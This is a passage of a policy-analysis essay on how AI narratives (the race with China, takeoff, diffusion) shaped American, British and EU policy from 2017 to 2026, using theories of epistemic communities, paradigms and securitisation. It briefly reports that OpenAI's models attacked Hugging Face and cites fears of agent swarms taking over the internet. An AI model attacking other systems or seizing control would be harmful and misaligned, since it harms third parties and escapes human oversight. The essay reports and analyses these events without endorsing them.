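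Ozone depletion is one of Haas's examples. Governments had no established interest in the invisible ozone layer until scientists explained what losing it would do. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) makes a similar case about nuclear weapons, arguing that American experts developed the idea of arms control, which then spread internationally. These experts belonged to several factions that had enough in common to unite against other schools of thought.

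Haas accepts that experts lose much of this influence when they split into opposing camps, because politicians then tend to settle the issue on political grounds. This seriously limits how well his account applies to AI, where Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor's sympathisers each come close to meeting his definition but disagree about causes and what counts as evidence. A minister can find well-qualified experts for either view, so the choice of adviser may largely determine the policy.

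The theory also has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on it had focused narrowly on groups of scientists, usually in single case studies. A single case can show that experts were involved when a policy changed, but not that the policy would have been different without them. Haas addressed this problem by comparing the same country over time, and by comparing countries with an active expert community to countries without one.

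### Britain's turn to monetarism

Hall applies the idea of a paradigm to government. A policy paradigm is the framework of ideas officials use to decide what sort of problem they face, which goals to pursue and which instruments to use. They take so much of it for granted that they rarely examine it as a whole. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of old people, the instrument might be a state pension, and its setting would be how much the pension pays. Hall sorts policy changes into three orders, according to how many of these three change, and tests the idea on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989.

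| Order | What changes | British example | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Settings | Yearly adjustments to the budget and to interest rates | Treasury officials |
| Second | Settings and instruments | Spending limits fixed in pounds, 1976 | Treasury and Bank of England officials |
| Third | Settings, instruments and goals | Keynesian to monetarist policy, mostly 1979–82 | Politicians and journalists |

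First-order change happened at least once a year. Officials controlled both the forecasts and the advice, and outside groups mostly failed to influence policy. A prime minister could push in one direction, as Edward Heath did in 1972 when he pressed for faster growth, but lacked the expertise to take over policymaking.

Second-order changes came when officials became dissatisfied with a policy instrument. In 1971 the Bank of England stopped limiting bank lending directly and relied on interest rates instead. Lending grew faster than the Bank expected, Heath resisted the higher interest rates it proposed, and M3, a broad measure of the money supply, rose by 60% in 1972–73. The government went back to direct controls. Until 1976, officials planned public spending by volume, such as the number of roads or teachers, and in 1974–75 spending rose by £4.9 billion more than their plans could account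 for. The 1976 spending limits, which gave each department a fixed sum, worked better.

Third-order change was a different kind of process. Keynesian officials thought the private economy was unstable, that governments should steady it by changing taxes and spending, and that unemployment was the main enemy. Monetarists thought the private economy was stable if left alone and blamed inflation on excessive growth in the money supply. They held that unemployment would settle at a "natural rate" whatever the Treasury did. Britain moved from one paradigm to the other roughly like this:

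1. In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Keynesian policy had long assumed a trade-off between them, so officials could neither predict this nor fully explain it.
2. Mistakes followed. The government underestimated inflation and made cost-of-living agreements in 1973 that fed it. In 1976 it tried to nudge the pound down, set off a run on the currency and had to turn to the International Monetary Fund.
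3. Governments patched the old approach with pay policies negotiated with the unions. This undermined one of its main attractions, which was that it could manage the economy without interfering in individual wages and prices.
4. The Treasury lost its near-monopoly on economic advice. MPs forced it to release its secret model of the economy, and new institutes, City analysts and journalists began to compete with it.
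5. Margaret Thatcher and a few allies took up monetarism, first against the leaders of their own party and then against the Labour government.
6. After the Conservatives won the 1979 election, Thatcher packed the cabinet's economic committees with monetarists, brought in an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser and promoted sympathetic civil servants. By 1982 the routines of the Treasury and the Bank had changed too.

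Britain's goals, budgets, appointments and the policy options it allowed showed that it had adopted monetarism, against the advice of most of its experts. Hall found that the great majority of government economists were almost as Keynesian in 1979 as they had been in 1970.

Evidence mattered more before the government adopted a doctrine than afterwards. A rival school at Cambridge lost credibility when its predictions about the budget deficit and the balance of payments failed in 1975–76, which helped to rule it out. Monetarism's central instrument, strict targets for the money supply measure M3, failed after the Thatcher government had adopted the doctrine. By 1985 the government had all but abandoned the targets, but it kept the fight against inflation as its first priority.

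Hall's orders of change apply fairly easily to AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ computing operations as a threshold for regulation. Raising that number would have been a first-order change, and replacing it with direct tests of what models can do would have been a second-order one. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order and made American leadership the overriding aim. That looks like third-order change, though Biden's order had lasted only fifteen months, hardly long enough for its approach to become a paradigm.

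Large failures don't always bring a new paradigm. According to *Paradigms and Paradox*, Hall's theory implies that the global financial crisis should have produced third-order change, meaning a change of paradigm, but it did not. Carstensen and Matthijs, in *Of Paradigms and Power*, reply that paradigms are more flexible than Hall allowed, and that much of the conflict is between people who share a paradigm's basic assumptions. AI narratives seem at least as flexible, judging by how easily people fitted DeepSeek's R1 into what they already believed.

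### When one security story wins

In *Narrative and the Making of US National Security*, Krebs (2015) studied American debates from the 1930s to the 2000s and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about failure. Krebs calls a narrative dominant when even critics have to argue within it to get a serious hearing. A narrative can become dominant only in an unsettled time, when several stories are respectable. It also needs a speaker with authority, usually the president in American security policy, who tells a story with characters and a plot instead of just arguing for a policy.

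President George W. Bush once succeeded in establishing a narrative and once failed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, there were several plausible accounts of what had happened and why, and Bush's story of a war on terror displaced the others. It shaped American policy for years, from the Guantanamo prison to the invasion of Iraq. In 2007 Bush tried to persuade Americans that the violence in Iraq was sectarian strife, which outside troops might calm, and not a civil war. Both descriptions stayed in common use. Bush held the same office both times, but by 2007 the debate had settled.

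Krebs argues that in security policy a disaster tends to protect the dominant narrative, whereas most scholars expect a disaster to discredit it. A war that goes badly weakens the president, and the opposition gains most by attacking how the president is running the war. Democrats called the Iraq war a distraction from the real war on terror, and so repeated the story that had justified the invasion. During the Korean War, conservative Republicans attacked President Truman for not containing communism consistently enough. Krebs thinks victories loosen a narrative because success gives leaders the authority to change it.

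*How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall* (Krebs, 2015) tracks the Cold War consensus through a sample of newspaper editorials for every year, coded by students. Krebs dates the consensus's decline earlier than the usual history, which has it collapsing in the late 1960s because of Vietnam. Editorials are a reasonable measure of what respectable people would say in print, but a weaker measure of what officials believed.

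Hall and Krebs may both be right, because they studied different kinds of failure. Keynesian officials couldn't explain why inflation and unemployment were rising together, but supporters of a security narrative can easily explain a defeat, since they already believe the enemy is dangerous. Supporters of the race narrative can do the same. If export controls fail to hold China back, they can say that the controls had too many loopholes. Similarly, most of the argument over DeepSeek was about how to stay ahead. By Krebs's logic, a president would find it easiest to drop the race narrative after a clear American success.

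### Naming a threat to survival

Governments can also use some stories to justify breaking their usual rules. Securitisation theory, as Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined it in 1998, explains how. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and if the audience agrees, it also accepts emergency measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind". E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* applies this definition to migration.

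E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* places issues on a scale from those nobody debates, through ordinary political issues, to those people treat as matters of survival. A speaker can move an issue up the scale only by persuading the audience. Critics of the theory add that this usually takes years of negotiation between several speakers and audiences rather than a single speech.

Those who believe in an AI race say the nation is under threat, and those who believe in a takeoff say humanity is, so they ask for different emergency measures. Governments are probably easier to persuade of a threat to the nation, because they already have ministries, budgets and secrecy laws for dealing with one. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to argue that governments should handle it under ordinary rules.

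The 2023 call to pause AI development was a failed attempt to get a government to adopt a narrative. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a series of Senate hearings on AI, accepted much of the warning but rejected the pause. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that several experts wanted a pause, but he told one hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush.

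### AI stories in hearings and documents

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the closest study of AI narratives inside a legislature. It covers all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and found three beliefs that people from the technology industry voiced and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

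Leach's best evidence is of caveats disappearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. People outside industry were optimistic too. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the letter calling for a pause, put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the American stock market.

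Leach concludes that industry shaped what senators believed, but the order of events doesn't always support this. William Dally of Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, though Senator Cory Booker had already used that image at the first. Senator Chris Coons also contrasted Chinese AI with AI that supports open societies at the first hearing, long before the head of a start-up warned against copying China's approach at the fifth. Senators and executives may both have been repeating ideas already common in Washington. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of witnesses, counting 21 in one place and saying elsewhere that industry supplied ten of sixteen.

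Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos on human extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on acceleration from the investor Marc Andreessen and on present harms from the Distributed AI Research Institute. They looked at each text's vision of the future, its values, its view of science and how much room it left for human choice. Each text offered a single remedy, respectively a global off switch, free markets and pressure from affected communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

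They also summarise two larger studies that look more directly at government. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) read official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four present AI as inevitable and disruptive but differ on what the country should do with it. They argue that such promises lock governments in to pursuing that future, because officials who have invested in it need it to arrive. Bakiner (2023) read 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. Interest groups differed in how they described AI's dangers, and they disagreed with the lawmakers about how the nature of AI should affect the rules.

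*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 widely discussed texts that the public and politicians were reading, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts wrote 13, people who feared catastrophe wrote 10, critics of both wrote 5, and the other 3 mixed views. Both enthusiasts and pessimists tended to write as if machines acted on their own and the future were already closing in. The researchers argue that this leaves voters less room to decide. That is plausible, but they didn't measure what readers or voters thought afterwards.

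Together, these studies show that certain beliefs about AI are common among companies, commentators and governments. None of them traces how a belief expressed in a text affected a government decision. There were also few federal decisions to trace. The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of the big technology companies, found that Congress made almost no progress on AI legislation during the period of the hearings.

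### Ideas or interests?

A sceptic would say that narratives don't drive decisions, because companies, ministries and parties already know what they want and pick whichever story helps them get it. Haas acknowledges a similar view among some political scientists, who expect leaders to listen only to experts whose advice serves goals the leaders already had.

The AI Now Institute provides some good evidence for the sceptic. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and within fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Backers of a National AI Research Resource first presented public computing power for researchers as a counterweight to the largest companies, but in 2024 a national security memorandum presented it as a way for America to compete. The project continued under the new justification, as you would expect if narratives only served to sell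 policies that people wanted for other reasons. Monetarism also suited the Conservatives, because it gave them new arguments for things they had long wanted, such as a smaller state and weaker unions.

Hall compares two Conservative governments, Heath's from 1970 and Thatcher's from 1979. Both came in promising lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller state, and both then faced rising unemployment and heavy pressure from business and unions to stimulate the economy. Heath gave in, with a famous U-turn, while Thatcher refused. Hall argues that Heath had no worked-out alternative to Keynesian economics, which recommended giving in, whereas Thatcher could cite monetarist theory as a reason to refuse. This is good evidence that ideas matter, but the two governments also differed in other ways. Thatcher had watched what happened to Heath, as Hall points out, and by 1979 voters were much more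 tired of the unions.

A deeper problem with the sceptic's view is that interests depend partly on beliefs. Someone who thinks superintelligence is three years away has different interests from someone who thinks it is a fantasy, even if they run the same company. Boine makes a related point about the charge that OpenAI talks about AGI only to inflate its value. OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI, and most of the people who first joined did so because they believed in that goal, before most of the money arrived.

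Narratives matter even more for a state than for a company or a lobby. Nobody in 2026 knows what a two-year lead in AI is worth, so the national interest can't settle the policy until someone has supplied a story about the lead's value. Interests explain more when the stakes are easy to count, as they are for a farm lobby seeking a subsidy or for Nvidia selling chips.

Telling the two views apart requires cases where either the story or the interests changed but not both. The research resource is one, since the policy stayed the same when the story changed. A policy that changed with the story, while the same companies, voters and rivals still wanted the same things, would support the view that ideas matter. Homolar (2023) points out in *How Narrative Politics Shapes American Military Might* that American defence spending fell surprisingly little after the Cold War, although its main justification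 had gone. That counts against the idea that policy simply tracks threats. But military contractors and the habit of seeing danger abroad both survived the Soviet Union, so we can't tell from this case which of them kept spending high.

A change of government is a poor test of whether a narrative influences policy. When Trump replaced Biden, the official narrative about AI changed, but so did the donors, the advisers and the party in charge. It would be much more informative if a president changed the narrative in the middle of a term, particularly if export licences and budgets then moved in a direction that the president's own backers had opposed. Comparing two countries with similar industries and different narratives, as Haas recommended, would also be much more informative.

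Private records can also help, since ministers who give the same reasons in cabinet papers as on television probably believe them. But they may believe them because it suits them, so the strongest evidence is a government that keeps to its story when doing so is against its interests, as Thatcher's did.

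## How has AI policy moved between narratives since 2017?

Every American administration since 2017 has described AI as a race with China, but the meaning of winning has kept changing, and policy has changed with it. The takeoff narrative reached the White House under President Biden, and officials mostly took it as a reason to race harder. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies used it to argue for slowing down. President Trump called their warnings a hoax, but two weeks later he signed a safety accord with them and ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence".

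| Period | What winning meant | Who pressed the case | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Military strength | The Pentagon, defence contractors, a national commission on AI | Asked for more military AI money |
| 2022 | The longest possible lead in chips | Security specialists who had joined the White House | Cut China off from advanced chips |
| 2023–2024 | Reaching AGI first | The same officials, AI companies, a large foundation | Tightened the chip controls, required safety reports |
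| 2025 | A world that runs on American technology | Investors in office, Nvidia | Dropped the safety rules, promoted exports |
| 2026 | The same, with some checks on dangerous models | Heads and employees of AI companies | Set up voluntary testing, an accord and a task force |

### China's plan and the first alarm

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the coming contest to the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what followed, drawing on a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim of how technology firms promoted the race narrative.

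Some firms saw early that the story of competition with China could help them. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg was courting the Chinese government in 2016, but when he testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

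Defence companies had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we" would own AI or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

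In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to governments. The commission's 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Unlike the warnings of 2017, the report gave officials a list of measures they could start on.

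### The chip controls and the people behind them

American policy had long been to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. Hall would probably call this a third-order change, because the goal changed as well as the instruments.

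WIRED's reporting, as summarised by Transformer, traces the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan both became technology advisers in the White House. This closely resembles Haas's account of experts who take posts in government and bring their beliefs with them. No AI crisis had pushed officials to act, as ChatGPT's release was still a month away, and Nvidia stood to lose a great deal of business.

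The evidence about what these officials were thinking is weaker. The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing Chinese military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance, and didn't mention AGI. Someone who once studied existential risk may still support a chip ban for ordinary military reasons.

After the release of ChatGPT, officials talked about AGI much more. Transformer describes three ideas that spread through Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. If all three were true, the race to AGI would have a permanent winner, and a shortage of chips might stop China from getting there. The officials who believed this tightened the chip export controls in October 2023. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports to most of the world and for the first time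 restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights. Axios reporters wrote that month that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". In March 2025 Buchanan told the podcaster Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable AI would quite likely arrive during Trump's term.

Under the takeoff narrative, governments should also control AI before it becomes too powerful, but Biden's officials did much less about that. Biden's October 2023 executive order made companies report the results of safety tests on their largest models, and the government set up a small institute to study such tests. These measures were modest, given that the officials thought AGI might be a few years away.

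Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and gets most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook, paid for much of this network. It funded the Georgetown centre, the think tank RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The foundation did not sell chips, so its influence is hard to describe as ordinary lobbying. Its funding showed that money can help a narrative into government even when the funder has no commercial motive.

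### Winning as market share

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next day, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." On 23 January, Trump signed another order that made American leadership the aim of AI policy. In an order he signed that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the Biden order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

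Trump's advisers still saw AI as a race, but no longer as a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Without AGI as the goal, there was much less reason to deny China chips. Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which called export controls "misguided", agreed. In May 2025 the administration scrapped Biden's January rule before companies had to comply with it.

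Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Most of its measures are meant to get people to build and use American technology: fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more government purchasing, and exports of American hardware, models and standards. In effect, the administration pursued the race narrative's goal using much of the diffusion narrative's method. Jeffrey Ding might approve of some of these measures, although he wants a country to spread AI through its own economy, which is a different task from selling it abroad.

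The official vocabulary barely changed after that. In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), a November order on using AI for science, Trump again wrote of a race for "global technology dominance". Although Biden's officials would have called it losing the race, he agreed two weeks later to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales.

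Vice President JD Vance had meanwhile read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, and he discussed it with the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025, weeks after its publication. He took the scenario seriously, but when Douthat raised the possibility of a pause, he asked whether China would pause too, or whether Americans would end up living under Chinese AI. The Action Plan, released two months later, calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for tests of the national security risks of advanced models, but nothing in it would slow anyone down. The scenario's main warning, that racing is what makes a takeoff dangerous, seems to have had very little effect on Vance.

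### What companies did with the race narrative

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, set up a website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to warn Californians that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he objected mainly that it covered only the most expensive models. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, ran advertisements against state AI laws on similar grounds. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Action Plan, and used it to argue for policies as different as faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an "open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed once somebody connects it to China.

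The four researchers also traced officials' ties to industry. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks had invested in several AI companies. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and oppose anything that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

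This is convincing evidence that firms promoted the narrative and gained from it, but not that they created it, since the Chinese plan came first and defence officials were independently alarmed. Anthropic and Nvidia cited the race on opposite sides of the export control dispute, so their use of it can't explain which side won.

Some advocates clearly believed what they said, as Transformer accepts. People who think that advanced AI will decide who rules, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use it to entrench a dictatorship, have good reason to want democracies to develop it first, whether or not they own shares. Matheny worked on these questions for years when there was little money in them. Aschenbrenner is harder to judge because the investment fund he built on his thesis is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. But a sincere believer would also invest in his own forecast, so the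 fund is weak evidence about his motives. The chip controls Amodei supports would hold back Chinese competitors, but supporting them also put him at odds with Nvidia, whose chips his industry depends on.

### June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be very good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials drafted an executive order to give the government early access to such models, and Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. He cancelled the signing that day, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, who had by then left the post of AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

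Trump signed a version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency to decide, using a classified test, which models have dangerous hacking skills. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of AI models.

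Many reporters described the order as scaled back. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the text was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. Both descriptions are fair. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable changes in this part of the order. The final text added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult and cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, though some people in industry had wanted 14.

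On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) argued that the department had done exactly what Trump's order promised not to do. That overstates it a little, because the clause says only that this section of the order creates no licensing power, and it left the department's existing export powers alone. But the criticism is right about the effect, since the government took a product off the market without any published standard for deciding which models were too dangerous. It used export controls, the policy tool most favoured in the race narrative, against one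 of America's leading AI companies.

### The companies ask for a way to slow down

Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the order to go further and require tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. David Sacks mocked this as a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences.

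On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which later gathered more than 1,300 signatures. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research. Fortune (2026) points out that they wanted to be able to slow down if that ever became necessary, and weren't yet asking anyone to do so.

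The letter is more careful than the 2023 call for a pause, which senators had dismissed as unrealistic. Its signatories accept the race narrative's description of the situation, including the claim that nobody can stop alone, but draw a different conclusion from it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nine years earlier, he had warned intelligence officials about a Chinese Manhattan Project.

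Four days earlier, over 100 companies had signed an open letter, published by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that asked Washington not to restrict models with downloadable weights. Huang's argument was also about American leadership. Google signed the letter, and some of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Also in July, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, citing this attack and AI's growing ability to build better AI. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He had earlier argued that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Altman backed him, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He thought international coordination would need the government's help.

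### From hoax to "super intelligence"

Trump wrote in reply two days later that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also wondered why an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

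Amodei and Altman wanted to slow development at the frontier, where their own companies were, and some of the people who signed the July letter are employees whose shares depend on growth. The cynical explanation for their position, that strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more, doesn't account for this. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, explains Trump's side of the dispute by listing what the race story offers him: a contest America is winning, enormous construction projects, a rising stock market, technology billionaires who want his attention, and now a set of experts telling him no. David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

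The public was more concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Congressional elections were due on 3 November, and voters in many places were angry about data centres.

On 29 September Trump reached an agreement with the heads of the main AI companies over lunch. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intend, and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution". It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. Still, it was a change for Trump, who had called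 the danger a hoax two weeks earlier.

The same day, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition.

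Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" uses the takeoff narrative's most important term without its original meaning. Under the existing legal definition, a spam filter probably counts as super intelligence, so a treaty to delay superintelligence would now need to clarify the term. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's view that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology while people were calling for limits on it, which seems the best explanation.

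On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. It reports directly to the president and the White House chief of staff, and brings together officials from intelligence, trade regulation and defence research. The Chinese commentator Mei (2026), in *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"*, saw this as a sign that Washington now treats AI as a national strategic project, and noted that the force resembles the cross-departmental groups that Chinese leaders like to set up. Mei also thought the new name would separate today's industry, which America wants to speed up, from future dangers, which it could regulate later. But the name can't separate them as the order stands, because the order uses it for both.

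Trump softened his language in November without changing his position much. Early in the month, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The goal is still to win the race with China, and that limits the policy options. An official can now propose voluntary tests and audits without sounding disloyal, which would have been difficult in 2025, but probably can't propose licensing.

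### Britain

Britain moved in the opposite direction for a while. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government picked Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead a new AI taskforce. Two months earlier, in a *Financial Times* essay, Hogarth had argued for slowing what he called the race to God-like AI. In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models.

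The Labour government that followed was much more interested in growth. In January 2025 Keir Starmer published a plan to spread AI through public services and build more computing power, which is close to the diffusion narrative. A month later the government, like the United States, refused to sign a declaration on AI at the Paris summit. It also renamed Hogarth's organisation the AI Security Institute. The institute kept testing models, and by then it had expert staff and a job to do, which helped it outlast the politicians who created it.

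On 30 November 2026 the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But in December *Business Quarter* reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that he wants international principles before a British AI law.

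Burnham has therefore accepted much of the takeoff narrative's diagnosis, and has so far responded with a committee and a diplomatic campaign. Britain's interests make this easier. It hosts Google DeepMind but has no company of its own that could win the race, so it would lose less from international rules than the United States would, and might gain some influence from them.

### The European Union

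The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before most officials had heard of large language models. The proposal treated AI much as the EU treats machinery or medical devices, with stricter rules for riskier uses. This fits the diffusion narrative's assumption that the danger depends on the use. ChatGPT, which did not fit this design, came out while lawmakers were still negotiating. They added separate duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The final law, in force since August 2024, is mostly ordinary product regulation, with a few rules that reflect the takeoff narrative.

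In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told a conference on the EU's budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. People who asked the Commission for its evidence learned that it had relied partly on public statements by the heads of American technology companies, including Altman and Amodei. Dozens of scientists then signed a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, because the executives' statements were marketing by people with a financial interest in them.

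The scientists were right about the sourcing. A public body that plans a seven-year budget should not take its forecast from the people selling the product, and this one could easily have asked independent researchers or forecasters. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, and the forecast looked much better at the end of 2026 than when the scientists wrote the letter. Altman and Amodei also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't, so it would have been better to cite them openly, next to people who disagreed.

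The episode is unusually useful as evidence because the Commission itself linked the text to an official, a connection that studies of AI narratives mostly lack. However, the evidence goes no further than the speech, and nobody has shown that the forecast affected any spending.

### Events, people or lobbying?

Events explain the timing of government action better than its content. Mythos came shortly before the June order. The attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings came before the accord, which Trump signed five weeks before an election. ChatGPT led lawmakers to change the European law when it was half written. But people also used events to defend decisions they had already made. David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order. Trump had revoked it on the day R1 came out, and the Republican platform had promised the revocation the summer before.

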